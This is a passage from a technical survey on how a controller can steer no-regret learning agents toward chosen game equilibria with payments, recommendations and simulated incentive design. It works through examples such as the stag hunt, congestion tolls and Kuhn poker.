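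This scheme does not make the target dominant. An agent's reason to comply depends on what the others do, which depends in turn on their reasons to comply. The proof avoids this circularity by showing that two agents rarely deviate on the same path, because the second to deviate would give up P. Each agent's partners therefore almost always comply where their choices affect its incentives, so the bonus α is enough to make it comply too. The controller can't rely on a very large P, because the agents' regret limit scales with the largest possible reward, so a larger P permits more mistakes.

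With regret of order √T, the distance from the target shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the average payment like T^(−1/8). Payments fall more slowly because deviations become rarer as T grows, but each one triggers a larger payment P. Halving the bound on distance takes 16 times as many rounds, and halving the bound on payments takes 256 times as many.

### Mixed targets

All these schemes aim at a pure target, but the best equilibrium of a game may require the agents to randomise. Payments alone cannot always produce such an equilibrium, even in a simultaneous game with two agents and two actions. Suppose each agent gains 1 if they choose the same action and loses 1 if they choose differently, and the controller wants their total payoff to be as low as possible. A controller that maximises everyone's welfare would have the same goal if the game also included a bystander that loses 10 whenever the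 two agents match. The best equilibrium for the controller is the one in which both agents choose each action with equal probability and so mismatch half the time.

Zhang and colleagues consider agents that, in every round, play a Nash equilibrium of the game with payments included, choosing a pure one if it exists. Such agents never have positive regret. If they play a matching pair, their total payoff is 2, which is not what the controller wants. If they play a mismatched pair as an equilibrium, the controller must pay each agent at least 2, because switching would raise that agent's payoff in the original game from −1 to 1.

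The agents randomise only if the payments leave no pure equilibrium. At each matching outcome, some agent must then prefer to switch actions. Following these preferences around the four outcomes shows that the same agent prefers to switch in both cases, and that it receives more than 2 at both mismatched outcomes. Every mismatch therefore costs the controller at least 2, so a controller that wants mismatches in half the rounds pays at least 1 per round on average, indefinitely.

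### How advice changes the target

Advice removes this obstacle. In each round the controller flips a separate coin for each agent and privately recommends A or B. An agent that hears "A" knows only that its partner is equally likely to play either action, so obeying and disobeying both earn zero on average. Obeying is therefore an equilibrium, and a small bonus for it makes it strictly better than disobeying. Because the controller randomises for the agents, each has only one strategy to learn, "follow the advice", and the payment schemes for pure targets apply.

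The controller can also coordinate its recommendations. In the example of the fast and slow service providers, each pure equilibrium gives one agent 6 and the other 4. A controller that flips one coin, then recommends the fast provider to the winner and the slow one to the loser, gives each an average of 5. The agent told "fast" earns 6 by obeying and 2 by disobeying, and the agent told "slow" earns 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. Neither gains by disobeying, so the plan is a correlated equilibrium.

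In a Bayes-correlated equilibrium, the recommendations can also depend on facts that the agents do not know. Suppose investing earns an agent 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, and conditions are good 40% of the time. Without advice, the agent does not invest. A controller that sees the conditions could recommend investing whenever they are good and in two thirds of the bad cases. A recommendation to invest is then right half the time, so the agent loses nothing on average by obeying, and it invests 80% of the time. Economists study such plans as information design or persuasion, and usually assume that the agent obeys. Zhang and colleagues instead prove that payments can lead no-regret learners to obey, with the average payment shrinking to zero. Their result covers every Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a class that includes all mixed Nash equilibria.

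Neither tool is enough by itself. Yorulmaz and colleagues compare advice, in the form of public signals, with payments that vanish on average in games with uncertain conditions:

| Target | Advice alone | Vanishing payments alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in strictly dominant strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bayes-correlated equilibrium | Not always | Not always | Yes |
| Any outcome the controller picks | Not always | Not always | Not always |

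Advice makes the game larger because the tree must also record what the controller recommended and who disobeyed. Zhang and colleagues limit this growth by having the controller stop advising once two agents have disobeyed. The number of endings can still rise to at most the cube of its original value. They call this bound very loose, but the guarantees worsen as the number of endings grows. To choose its recommendations, the controller must also see everything that happens in the game, including chance events and private information.

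### Computing the best target while steering

So far the controller has known its target from the start. It may instead know only its objective, such as total welfare, and have to find the equilibrium that maximizes it. It could first compute the best Bayes-correlated equilibrium by linear programming and then steer towards it. Computing this equilibrium takes polynomial time, but for a large game it requires far more computation than a single step of a learning algorithm.

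Zhang and colleagues let the controller learn alongside the agents by running its own no-regret algorithm over possible plans of advice. Each plan's score is its value to the controller if everyone obeyed, divided by a weight λ, minus a penalty. The penalty is what the agents would gain by playing their current strategies instead of obeying, if the other agents obeyed. Because λ grows with the number of rounds, the penalty increasingly outweighs the plan's value to the controller. The controller therefore drops advice that agents would want to disobey and moves to the plan it values most among those that remain.

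With full observation, the average payment, the distance from obedience and the controller's shortfall from its best equilibrium shrink like T^(−1/6). The method also works if the agents can use only some of their strategies and the controller doesn't know which, as long as obedience is one of them. The controller then approaches the best plan that withstands the deviations available to the agents, which may be better than any plan that withstands every possible deviation.

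Zhang and colleagues extended the method to simultaneous games in which the controller sees only the moves, but left the same problem open for sequential games. Yorulmaz and Başar have since solved it for extensive-form correlated equilibria, in which the controller reveals each recommendation only when an agent reaches the relevant decision. Their controller does not need to know the agents' payoffs at the start, but they assume more about the learners. The controller labels each round with a context, and every agent must learn separately and without regret within each context.

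If regret grows like √T, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the guarantees for sequential games compare as follows:

| Task | What the controller sees | Cap on a payment | Average payment | Distance from target | Rounds needed to halve the payment bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a given target | Full plans | Constant | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Reach a given target | Moves only | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | 256 times as many |
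| Find the best target and reach it | Full plans | Constant | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| Find the best target and reach it (Yorulmaz and Başar) | Moves only | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | 256 times as many |

### What it means to reach a target

These theorems compare average outcomes with the target. If the target is pure, the average can approach it only if the agents follow it in nearly every round. But any particular round, including the last, may still miss the target. The number of misses and the total payment may also keep growing even as their averages per round fall.

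For a mixed target without advice, an average is much less informative, because agents can cycle forever while their average play matches the equilibrium, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

Many learning rules behave this way. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies a family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader, which includes multiplicative weights. An agent using one of these rules chooses the strategy that maximises its total payoff so far minus a penalty, which keeps it from committing to one action too quickly. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if learners that start close to it stay close and eventually converge to it. In the continuous-time version of these rules, only strict equilibria, where every agent has exactly one best reply, can be asymptotically stable. A mixed equilibrium is never strict,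 because an agent that randomises must be indifferent between the actions it randomises over.

The proof uses the agents' running payoff totals. Flokas and colleagues show that, in every game, a cloud of possible starting totals changes shape as it evolves but keeps the same volume. Convergence to a mixed equilibrium that uses all the actions would require the cloud to shrink towards a point, which constant volume rules out. The argument doesn't rule out convergence to a strict equilibrium, because the total for the best action can pull ahead of the others without limit while the strategy settles down. A longer argument rules out convergence to equilibria that mix only some of the actions.

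Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria attract these learners, so the two properties coincide for this family. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) finds that the same division holds with high probability when agents have only partial information. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) unifies these results under one principle for regularised learning in general.

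When learners don't converge, their behavior depends on the game. In the stag hunt, they usually drift to one of the pure equilibria. In two-agent zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, Flokas and colleagues cite work showing that almost all paths circle a fully mixed equilibrium at a constant distance. When the agents learn in discrete steps, they spiral away from that equilibrium, and their paths can become chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow large.

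A controller that uses the bonus and compensation avoids these problems. The bonus makes even a tied equilibrium strict, and advice replaces a mixed target with the pure strategy of obeying. Learners of this family that come close to complying therefore stay close from round to round.

Another gap in the definition of success is that it compares only the endings the agents reach, so their plans for other situations may differ from the target. The full-observation bonus partly closes this gap by rewarding what an agent would do after another agent deviates. A controller that sees only moves cannot check or reward behaviour in situations that never arise. If an accident later takes the agents off the usual path, the convergence guarantee does not cover what they do next.

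### Experiments with learning algorithms

Steering worked much faster in experiments than in the worst cases the theorems describe. Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme for observed moves on four small games. The first was a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game. In the second, two players placed ships on 2 × 2 grids and fired at each other. In the third, two ridesharing drivers competed for passengers and earned nothing from a request if both arrived at once. In the fourth, a smuggler could load an illegal item and offer bribes to a sheriff, who decided whether to inspect the cargo.

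All the agents learned with CFR+, an algorithm that tracks regret separately at each decision point. The controller computed the best equilibrium in advance. "Best" meant the highest total payoff in three of the games, and the best result for the first player in poker, where payoffs always sum to zero. A high total payoff can be undesirable by other standards. In the smuggling game, for example, the total is highest when an illegal cargo goes through without inspection.

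Zhang and colleagues found the parameter values from their theorem too extreme for practical use, so they kept P constant and adjusted α according to how far the agents currently were from complying. Steering began after ten rounds without payments. In most cases, a cap of 8 or less was enough for the agents to reach the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, a stronger result than the theorem guarantees. Larger values of P sped up convergence but raised the payments.

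These results do not contradict the impossibility proof for constant caps. That proof needs many agents, and the games in the experiments had two or three. In a three-agent version of the stag hunt, the rare ending would require a payment of only slightly more than 1.5. The experiments also used one learning algorithm, which, unlike the agents in the proofs, doesn't try to exploit the controller. The experiments show that steering can be practical in small games when conditions favor the controller, but they don't test how the required payments grow with the number of agents.

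Yorulmaz and Başar also used CFR+ agents to test their method of finding the target during steering. In two-player Kuhn poker, average payments, disobedience and the controller's shortfall all declined over 50,000 steering rounds after an unsettled start. In their stag hunt, agents obeyed the controller well before they hunted together. From ten starting points, they first moved towards a strategy of hunting half the time, because the controller's early recommendations were close to random.

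## Finding rewards by simulating how the agents will respond

A city that wants less congestion usually has an objective, such as low total travel time, and a few prices it can change, but rarely a target route for each driver. It could pick some tolls, predict which roads drivers will settle on, score the result and adjust the tolls. Several research groups have automated this loop, with simulated agents in place of the drivers. The controller usually sends no advice and has a limited set of payments or charges, so it may be unable to make the outcome it wants a dominant choice.

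### Two nested problems

The controller's task is to

maximise F(θ, x) over θ, where x must belong to E(θ).

Here θ stands for the numbers the controller can set, such as the tolls on three roads. Each choice of θ changes the agents' payoffs and so creates a new game. E(θ) is the set of equilibria of that game, and x is the equilibrium the agents reach. F is the controller's score, often the agents' welfare minus the cost of the payments. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation because the controller chooses θ at the upper level and the agents play the resulting game at the lower level.

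Scoring a single θ takes a lot of computation because the controller has to solve a whole game. A deeper problem is that E(θ) may contain several equilibria. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) points out that the score is then not well defined until the controller adds a rule for choosing among them. The optimistic rule picks the best equilibrium for the controller, and the pessimistic rule picks the worst.

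*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) uses the optimistic rule for a controller that pays several agents who don't affect one another. Optimism is a mild assumption there, because an agent with two equally good plans loses nothing by following the one the controller prefers, and a tiny payment would make that plan strictly better. But in the stag hunt, when both agents gather, one that switches to hunting alone loses 2. Optimism in that game means assuming that both agents already hunt.

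### A flat subsidy in the stag hunt

Suppose the controller pays each agent s whenever it hunts, and scores the result by the agents' total original payoff minus the controller's payments. Without the subsidy, an agent prefers to hunt if its partner hunts with probability above 2/3. The subsidy lowers this threshold to (2 − s)/3, but joint gathering remains an equilibrium until s exceeds 2. Joint hunting scores 10 − 2s, while joint gathering scores 4 for any s because neither agent receives the subsidy.

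A simulator that always returns the best equilibrium recommends no subsidy (s = 0) and predicts a score of 10, but almost three quarters of starting pairs end up gathering under that choice. A simulator that assumes the worst equilibrium predicts a score of at most 4 for any s up to 2. It therefore recommends a subsidy just over 2, which costs just over 4 per round for as long as both agents hunt.

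Strictly speaking, the pessimistic problem has no solution, because any subsidy above 2 could be slightly smaller and still work. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives a continuity condition that rules out such cases. The stag hunt violates it because joint gathering disappears abruptly as s passes 2. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) has a smaller example, in which a leader picks a number x to minimise |x| + y, and a follower then picks y between 0 and 1 to maximise xy. At x = 0, every y is equally good for the follower, so |x| + y could be anything from 0 to 1. An optimistic leader picks 0, whereas a pessimistic one picks a negative number as close to 0 as possible.

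Simulating the learning agents gives an answer between these extremes. If both agents initially hunt with probability p, they move toward joint hunting when s exceeds 2 − 3p.

| Outcome the simulator returns | Recommended subsidy | Cost per round once both hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Where learners end up if both start at 50% hunting | Just over 0.5 | Just over 1 |
| Where learners end up if both start at 10% hunting | Just over 1.7 | Just over 3.4 |
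| Worst equilibrium | Just over 2 | Just over 4 |

All these simulators use the right payoffs and differ only in which equilibrium they predict. If a controller relied on the second row but the agents it was steering hunted 40% of the time, they would drift to gathering.

The conditional payment from the section on dominant actions avoids the dilemma. Offering slightly more than 2 for hunting beside a gatherer gives a score of 10 under both the optimistic and the pessimistic rule. A pessimistic simulator would find this payment if θ included it. An optimistic simulator would not favor it over paying nothing, because it predicts 10 either way. The conditions the controller can attach to its payments therefore matter as much as how it searches. A toll that depends only on a driver's own road is a flat charge, so it cannot compensate the driver for what others choose.

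### Black-box search

The most direct method treats the simulated game as a black box that turns payments into a score. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) let simulated agents learn until they settle, record the controller's score, and use Bayesian optimisation to choose the next payments. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far to pick the most promising payments to try next, which matters when each trial requires a full training run. The controller needs a simulator and the agents' reward functions, or a good approximation of them, but not a formula for its own score.

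Their method is for Markov potential games. In a Markov game, the agents' actions affect both their payoffs and the situation they face next. It is a potential game if a single function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its strategy. Traffic games in which drivers slow each other down often have this property.

In one experiment, agents sent traffic across a network of 8 junctions and 13 road segments based on part of London. The controller's goal was to spread traffic evenly, and it could charge tolls that varied with the flow on a road. After 150 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, it had chosen three roads to toll, and the agents' total welfare was considerably higher than without tolls. Mguni and colleagues also applied the method to 2,000 simulated agents choosing where to locate, like taxi drivers spreading out across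 a city.

Any strategy that maximises the potential is a Nash equilibrium, but other equilibria may exist. The stag hunt is also a potential game. Its potential is 2 for joint gathering, 1 for joint hunting and 0 for a mismatch, so the potential is highest at the outcome both agents like less. A subsidy s raises the potential of joint hunting to 1 + 2s, which exceeds 2 when s > 0.5. A simulator that found the highest potential would therefore select a subsidy just over 0.5. However, simulated learners can also settle on the equilibrium with the lower potential, and the convergence result in Mguni and colleagues' paper does not specify which equilibrium they reach.

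Bayesian optimisation also works best when similar payments lead to similar scores. But the equilibrium that learners reach can jump as the payments change, even if the equilibria themselves change continuously, as Mguni and colleagues argue. If both agents start with a 50% chance of hunting, the score jumps from 4 to 9 as the subsidy passes 0.5. Testing only smaller subsidies would give no sign of this improvement.

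### Following the gradient

Black-box search learns one score from each simulation. A gradient also shows in which direction to change the payments. Suppose v(θ, x) collects the slopes of the agents' payoffs with respect to their own strategies. At an equilibrium where the agents can adjust their strategies in every direction, all these slopes are zero. Differentiating v(θ, x) = 0 shows how the equilibrium moves when the payments change:

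dx/dθ = −(∂v/∂x)⁻¹ ∂v/∂θ

The controller combines this with the effect of x on its score, then moves θ in the direction that raises the score.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) use this formula in *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* for games between two agents with opposite interests. They add a small reward for randomising (entropy regularisation), which makes the equilibrium unique. In their experiments, the controller adjusted two bonuses placed on a small grid to get the players to visit more of it. One game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collected resources, and the other was a chase between a predator and its prey. The gradient method needed about 5 rounds of adjustment, compared with 12 for Bayesian optimisation and 100 for a search over a fixed grid of values. Each round took 3.5 hours with gradients and 3 hours without, so the totals were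 roughly 18, 36 and 300 hours.

In the stag hunt, following the gradient does not lead the controller to raise the subsidy s, because the gradient describes only small movements of the current equilibrium. If the simulated agents both gather, raising s slightly from any value below 2 changes neither their behaviour nor the score, so the gradient is zero. If they both hunt, the gradient is −2 and the controller lowers the subsidy. Wang and colleagues prove that their method approaches a point where the gradient is zero, provided that the lower-level solver converges and the score is smooth enough. But the gradient is also zero when the controller pays nothing and the agents gather forever.

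Their proof covers only zero-sum games, so it does not apply to the stag hunt. To extend the method, Wang and colleagues require the game to be monotone, which roughly means that when agents move in one direction, their incentives do not push them further that way. The stag hunt is not monotone, because more hunting by one agent makes hunting more attractive to the other.

Regularisation can still force a single equilibrium in the stag hunt, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose each agent hunts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/η)), where d is the advantage of hunting over gathering and η measures how randomly the agent chooses. There are several equilibria when η is below about 0.32, and only one when it is above. At η = 0.5, each agent hunts about 2% of the time in the single equilibrium. The controller's problem is then well defined because its assumption about randomness has selected an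 equilibrium in which agents almost always gather.

### Adjusting payments while the agents learn

The methods described so far wait for the agents to settle before each change in payments. In *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) instead have the agents take one learning step and the controller take one gradient step in each round. The controller computes its gradient using the agents' current strategies in place of the equilibrium. This gradient is wrong at first, but it becomes accurate if the agents catch up with the changing payments, so the controller reduces its step size faster than the agents reduce theirs. The controller also needs to know how the agents' payoffs depend on their strategies and the payments.

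Their proof assumes that the equilibrium x* is strongly stable. For every joint strategy x, this requires

Σᵢ λᵢ ⟨vᵢ(x), x*ᵢ − xᵢ⟩ ≥ D(x*, x)

where λᵢ is a positive weight for agent i, vᵢ is the slope of its payoff, and D measures the distance from x to the equilibrium. The inner product on the left measures how strongly the agents' incentives point toward x*. Wherever the agents start, their combined incentives must therefore pull them to the same equilibrium, so no other can exist. The stag hunt without payments fails this test, because agents that gather have no incentive to move toward joint hunting.

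If the condition holds and the upper-level problem is strongly convex, meaning that its objective is clearly curved around a single optimum, the payments converge to the best possible ones. For agents that choose among a finite number of actions, the bound on the expected squared error shrinks like k^(−2/7) after k rounds, so halving it takes about 11 times as many rounds. If the upper-level problem isn't convex, the method may reach only a local optimum.

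Liu and colleagues tested the speed of their method on a simulated market of 100 polluting firms, each with its own emission tax. It took 813 rounds and 2.1 seconds. The two methods that solved for the equilibrium in every round needed fewer rounds, 626 and 519, but took 11.3 and 71.6 seconds. In a second test, the controller set tolls on 20 links of the Sioux Falls road network, a standard test case in traffic research. The method worked when each update mixed in a small amount of uniformly random behaviour, but failed after a few rounds without this.

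Liu and colleagues suggest that when a game has several separate equilibria, the agents' own dynamics will select the most likely one. This is reasonable if the simulation starts where the real agents start. In the stag hunt, the recommended subsidy then depends on the starting point, as in the middle rows of the table.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a controller that calculates how a payment changes the agents' next learning steps and how their new behaviour then affects the controller's score. The method doesn't rely on an equilibrium, so it suits agents that never settle down, but the controller must be able to differentiate through the agents' learning rule.

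### Learning payments that make cooperation dominant

The controller in *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) tries to make cooperation dominant for every agent. It does this without predicting an equilibrium or assuming anything about the learning rule.

The controller uses records of the agents' play to estimate the long-run value of each action, both for the whole group and for the agent that takes it. Where the best action for the group differs from the best action for the agent, the controller adjusts the payments until the two actions match. It also penalises payments where they already match.

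Guresti and colleagues tried this on a repeated stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and payments between 0 and 2. Hunting beside a hunter already earned 4 rather than 3, so the controller only needed to add a payment of more than 1 for hunting beside a gatherer. After training, hunting was the better choice in both cases, by both single-round payoffs and estimated long-run values. The controller had learned from data a payment much like the conditional one worked out above.

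The method also worked in somewhat larger games. In Escape Room, some agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. The best total is 28 with five agents and two needed at the lever, and 45 with ten agents and five needed. Guresti and colleagues' controller reached both totals. Yang and colleagues' method reached 28 in the same experiments, but Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce its published success in the ten-agent game.

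In Cleanup, one agent has to clear waste so that apples grow for both. Guresti and colleagues' controller matched the score of agents that shared one reward, and it learned not to give extra reward to the agent that harvested the apples. But results varied widely late in training, when the agents' behaviour drifted from what the controller had learned. To stabilise training, Guresti and colleagues restarted the agents from scratch every 1,000 episodes, which may not be possible with deployed agents. The dominance in these larger games also relies on estimated values and has not been proved.

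### A network that predicts equilibria

All these methods repeat their search when the game changes. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) instead trains a neural network once to design payments for a family of games. This network, the mechanism generator, receives a description of a game and produces modified payoffs. A second network, trained beforehand and frozen, predicts the resulting equilibrium. The system scores that equilibrium and sends gradients back through the second network to improve the first.

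The predicted equilibria are correlated or coarse correlated, and no agent can gain more than 0.01 by deviating from them. Thoma and colleagues prefer them to Nash equilibria because they form a connected set. From this set, the system selects the distribution over outcomes with the highest entropy, the one closest to uniform. This choice is unique and changes smoothly enough with the payoffs for gradients to exist almost everywhere.

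Thoma and colleagues tested the system on three tasks, using two-agent games with between 2 and 16 actions per agent. In contract design, the controller sees the result of the agents' work but not what each agent did. For example, a father who will come home to a finished Christmas tree, a burnt one or none must decide what to promise his two children for each result. In machine scheduling, agents choose where to run their jobs, and the controller charges taxes to make the last machine finish sooner. The third task was to construct a game with a given equilibrium.

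To check the prediction network, they recalculated the equilibria with an exact solver. The gains shrank:

| Task | Equilibrium | Average change, predicted | Games not made worse | Average change, exact solver | Games not made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: controller's payoff (higher is better) | Correlated | +0.25 | 79% | +0.05 | 52% |
| Contracts: controller's payoff (higher is better) | Coarse correlated | +0.33 | 83% | +0.20 | 75% |
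| Scheduling: finishing time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 | 88% | −0.096 | 57% |
| Scheduling: finishing time (lower is better) | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | 99% | −0.050 | 84% |

In the first row, the controller did worse with the contracts than without them in almost half of the games. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may exploit errors in the prediction network, producing games whose predicted equilibria are better than the real ones. They propose to keep training the prediction network on the generator's games. A further local search with the exact solver raised the gain in the first row from 0.05 to 0.29, and the share of games in which the controller was no worse off rose to 93%. But this loses the speed that motivated the approach, because each game again needs its own search.

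Constructing a game with a desired equilibrium was also harder with the exact solver. Thoma and colleagues measured the gap between the resulting equilibrium and the desired one by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For correlated equilibria, the gap was 0.056 with predicted equilibria and 0.175 with exact ones. A game whose equilibrium was uniform had a gap of 0.400.

Even an exact solver doesn't settle which equilibrium the agents will play. In contract design, Thoma and colleagues note that the highest-entropy equilibrium never gives the most optimistic estimate of the controller's payoff, which offers some, but limited, protection if the agents play another one. In the stag hunt without payments, the highest-entropy exact correlated equilibrium has both agents hunting in 37% of rounds, both gathering in 26% and a mismatch in the rest, for a predicted score of about 6.2.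 A subsidy just over 2 would score just under 6, and smaller subsidies do worse. A controller that assumes the highest-entropy equilibrium would therefore offer no flat subsidy, just like an optimistic one, and would score 4 if the learners drifted to gathering. It would choose the conditional payment if available, since this raises the predicted score to 10.

The amount of computation the method needs also grows in proportion to the number of joint outcomes. If each agent has 16 actions, two agents have 256 joint outcomes and five have more than a million.

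### Where the proofs stop

None of the convergence proofs covers a group of large neural-network agents. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes a strongly stable equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues' proof assumes a unique one. Even when agents don't interact, the controller's problem can have many local optima, and Wei and colleagues prove convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. A neural network's payoff is not a simple, single-peaked function of its parameters. Several networks learning together can also reach different outcomes depending on their initial parameters and chance.

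The gradient also becomes impractical to compute exactly at that scale, because the formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each strategy parameter. For agents with a million parameters in total, this matrix has a trillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the solvers covered by their proof with a practical neural-network algorithm, so the theorem doesn't cover the method whose speed they reported.

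Some recent systems use a language model for the outer search. The model writes a reward function as code and revises it based on the training results. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) applies this to cooperating agents and gives the model measurements of which actions the rewards favour. In earlier systems, the model had to infer which incentive had caused a failure. Searching over code can cover reward functions that a fixed set of parameters leaves out, but it still judges them by simulated outcomes.

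Rewards that work well in simulation can fail in reality, even with a single agent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a reward function that a language model developed for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, without varying physical conditions such as friction. The real robot did not move forward when it used the resulting behaviour. With several agents, the controller also has to try different starting behaviours. In the stag hunt, starting the simulated agents at 10% hunting would show that a subsidy of just over 0.5 is too small. In a game with thousands of possible strategies, a controller can test only some of the starting points, so it may miss a bad equilibrium that the agents would reach only from the others.

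## When the controller misjudges what the agents want

The controller chooses its payments based on the agents' payoffs, which it may have wrong. Suppose that in the original stag hunt it offers 2.5 to any agent that hunts while its partner gathers. If the controller is right about the payoffs, hunting becomes dominant, and it pays nothing once both agents hunt.

Now suppose joint gathering is worth 3 to each agent, but the controller believes it is worth 2. A lone hunter earns 2.5 from the controller but could earn 3 by gathering, so joint gathering is still an equilibrium. If both agents start by hunting less than a third of the time, they learn to gather. The controller then pays nothing, just as it would if both agents hunted, so it can't detect the failure from its payments and has to watch what the agents do.

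Suppose instead that gathering beside a hunter is really worth 6, not 4. An agent then prefers to gather beside a hunter (6 against 5), so joint hunting is not an equilibrium. Because of the payment, an agent also prefers to hunt beside a gatherer (2.5 against 2). Two learners that start with even slightly different strategies end up with one hunting and the other gathering, and the controller pays 2.5 every round. Had it known the true payoffs, it could have kept both agents hunting for just over 2 per round by also paying each a little more than 1 whenever both hunted.

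A more generous offer helps only if the controller has underestimated the value of joint gathering. Offering 10 to a lone hunter would cover that mistake, and the controller would still pay nothing when the agents hunt together. But if gathering beside a hunter is worth 6, the controller would end up paying a lone hunter 10 every round. The controller therefore most needs to know what each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from the target.

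### What behaviour can reveal

An agent's behaviour reveals only the differences in reward between its own actions. A controller that sees only behaviour therefore can't tell the stag hunt from the game described earlier, which has the same learning paths but rewards joint gathering more than joint hunting. The controller can find out whether joint hunting is an equilibrium, but not whether it leaves the agents better off than joint gathering.

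The controller also can't learn the size of the differences just by watching the agents. If two agents always gather, gathering is presumably the better reply to a gatherer, but its advantage could be 0.1 or 2. Raising the payment for hunting until an agent switches may not reveal the advantage, because a no-regret learner responds to its whole history. If an agent has earned 500 more than any fixed action would have, it can play badly for hundreds of rounds without having any regret, and the controller can't infer its payoffs from its choices in those rounds.

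### Paying until the agent is indifferent

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues solve this problem by lowering the payment for whatever the agent plays. Consider a single agent with m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. The controller begins by offering 1 for every action. After each round t, it sets

pᵗ⁺¹ = Π[pᵗ − ηxᵗ]

Here pᵗ is the list of payments, xᵗ is the list of the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, and η is the step size, equal to √(m/T) for T rounds. Π denotes moving to the nearest list in which every payment is between 0 and 2 and the payments add up to m. With two actions, the update lowers the payment for the action the agent favoured and raises the other payment by the same amount.

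The controller is in effect playing a zero-sum game against the agent, trying to keep the agent's total reward low. It doesn't need to know the payoffs, because its update uses only the agent's play. When both sides of a zero-sum game have vanishing regret, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In this game, the equilibrium payments cancel the payoff differences between the agent's actions.

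In the scaled stag hunt, an agent whose partner always hunts earns 1 from hunting and 0.8 from gathering. The average payments approach 0.9 for hunting and 1.1 for gathering, so both actions earn 1.9 in total. From these payments, the controller learns that hunting is worth 0.2 more than gathering. If the partner always gathers, the average payments approach 1.2 for hunting and 0.8 for gathering, so the controller learns that hunting is worth 0.4 less.

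A lemma limits the error. Let u be the agent's payoffs with their average subtracted. If neither side can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, the payments have the form

p = 1 − u + z

where the absolute values of the errors in z add up to at most 4mε. To see why, note that payments of exactly 1 − u would give the agent 1 whatever it did. The controller can always choose them, so at such a near-equilibrium the agent earns at most 1 + ε. Suppose the errors added up to more than 4mε. Because the payments have a fixed sum, the positive and negative errors cancel, so the positive ones would add up to more than 2mε. At least one of the m actions would then be worth more than 1 + 2ε, and the agent could gain more than ε by switching to it.

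The lemma applies to the average payments. The payments in any single round may keep cycling, much like play in rock-paper-scissors.

### Why several agents need signals

When there are several agents, the controller has to keep the others' actions fixed while it measures one agent. It sends each of the others a signal that names an action, and pays that agent 2 for playing it. Obeying is then better by at least 1, because no original payoff exceeds 1. The agent being measured receives a signal that names no action, and the controller adjusts that agent's payments as before. The controller repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions, which takes four phases in the stag hunt.

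The signals also prevent an agent's past gains from offsetting later bad play. Without them, an agent could build up a large surplus over every fixed action while the controller was measuring the other agents. It could then play arbitrarily for a long time while the controller was measuring it, and still have low regret overall. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that each agent has low regret under each signal separately. They leave open whether payments alone would be enough with several agents.

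This method makes the agents play every combination of actions, including the ones the controller wants to prevent. Because the payments stay within fixed limits, the agent being measured must play all its actions about equally often in the long run. To learn what two delivery robots gain by entering the same square, the controller would have to get them to do so many times, risking a collision each time.

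The controller can measure less if it already has a pure target, meaning one fixed action for each agent. It can offer agents that comply when others don't a reward large enough to outweigh anything they could gain by not complying. It then only has to measure what each agent would gain by deviating alone. For ten agents with two actions each, this takes 10 phases instead of 5,120. Each agent still has to deviate many times while the controller measures its gain.

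### How long measurement takes and what it costs

Suppose an agent's regret over T rounds is at most C√T. With one agent, the method learns all payoff differences to within ε in on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. With several agents, the number of rounds is still proportional to 1/ε², times a polynomial in C and the number of joint outcomes M. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds.

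No method can do much better as ε shrinks. An agent could act as if its payoffs differed slightly from the true ones and still keep its regret within the limit. The controller couldn't distinguish it from an agent that really had those payoffs. Zhang and colleagues show that this ambiguity alone requires at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 2,500 for C = 1 and ε = 0.01. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to nM for n agents, because a round may reveal only one joint outcome. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint outcomes, so learning the whole game soon becomes impractical.

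Measurement is also expensive. In the scaled stag hunt, the controller pays about 3 per round, 2 to the agent it holds in place and about 1 to the agent it is measuring. In some games, there is no cheap way to measure. Suppose one agent earns nothing from one action and 1 from another, which reduces everyone else's payoffs to zero. The controller learns about the others only in rounds when it pays this agent at least 1 to avoid the harmful action.

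### The safety margin and the best plan

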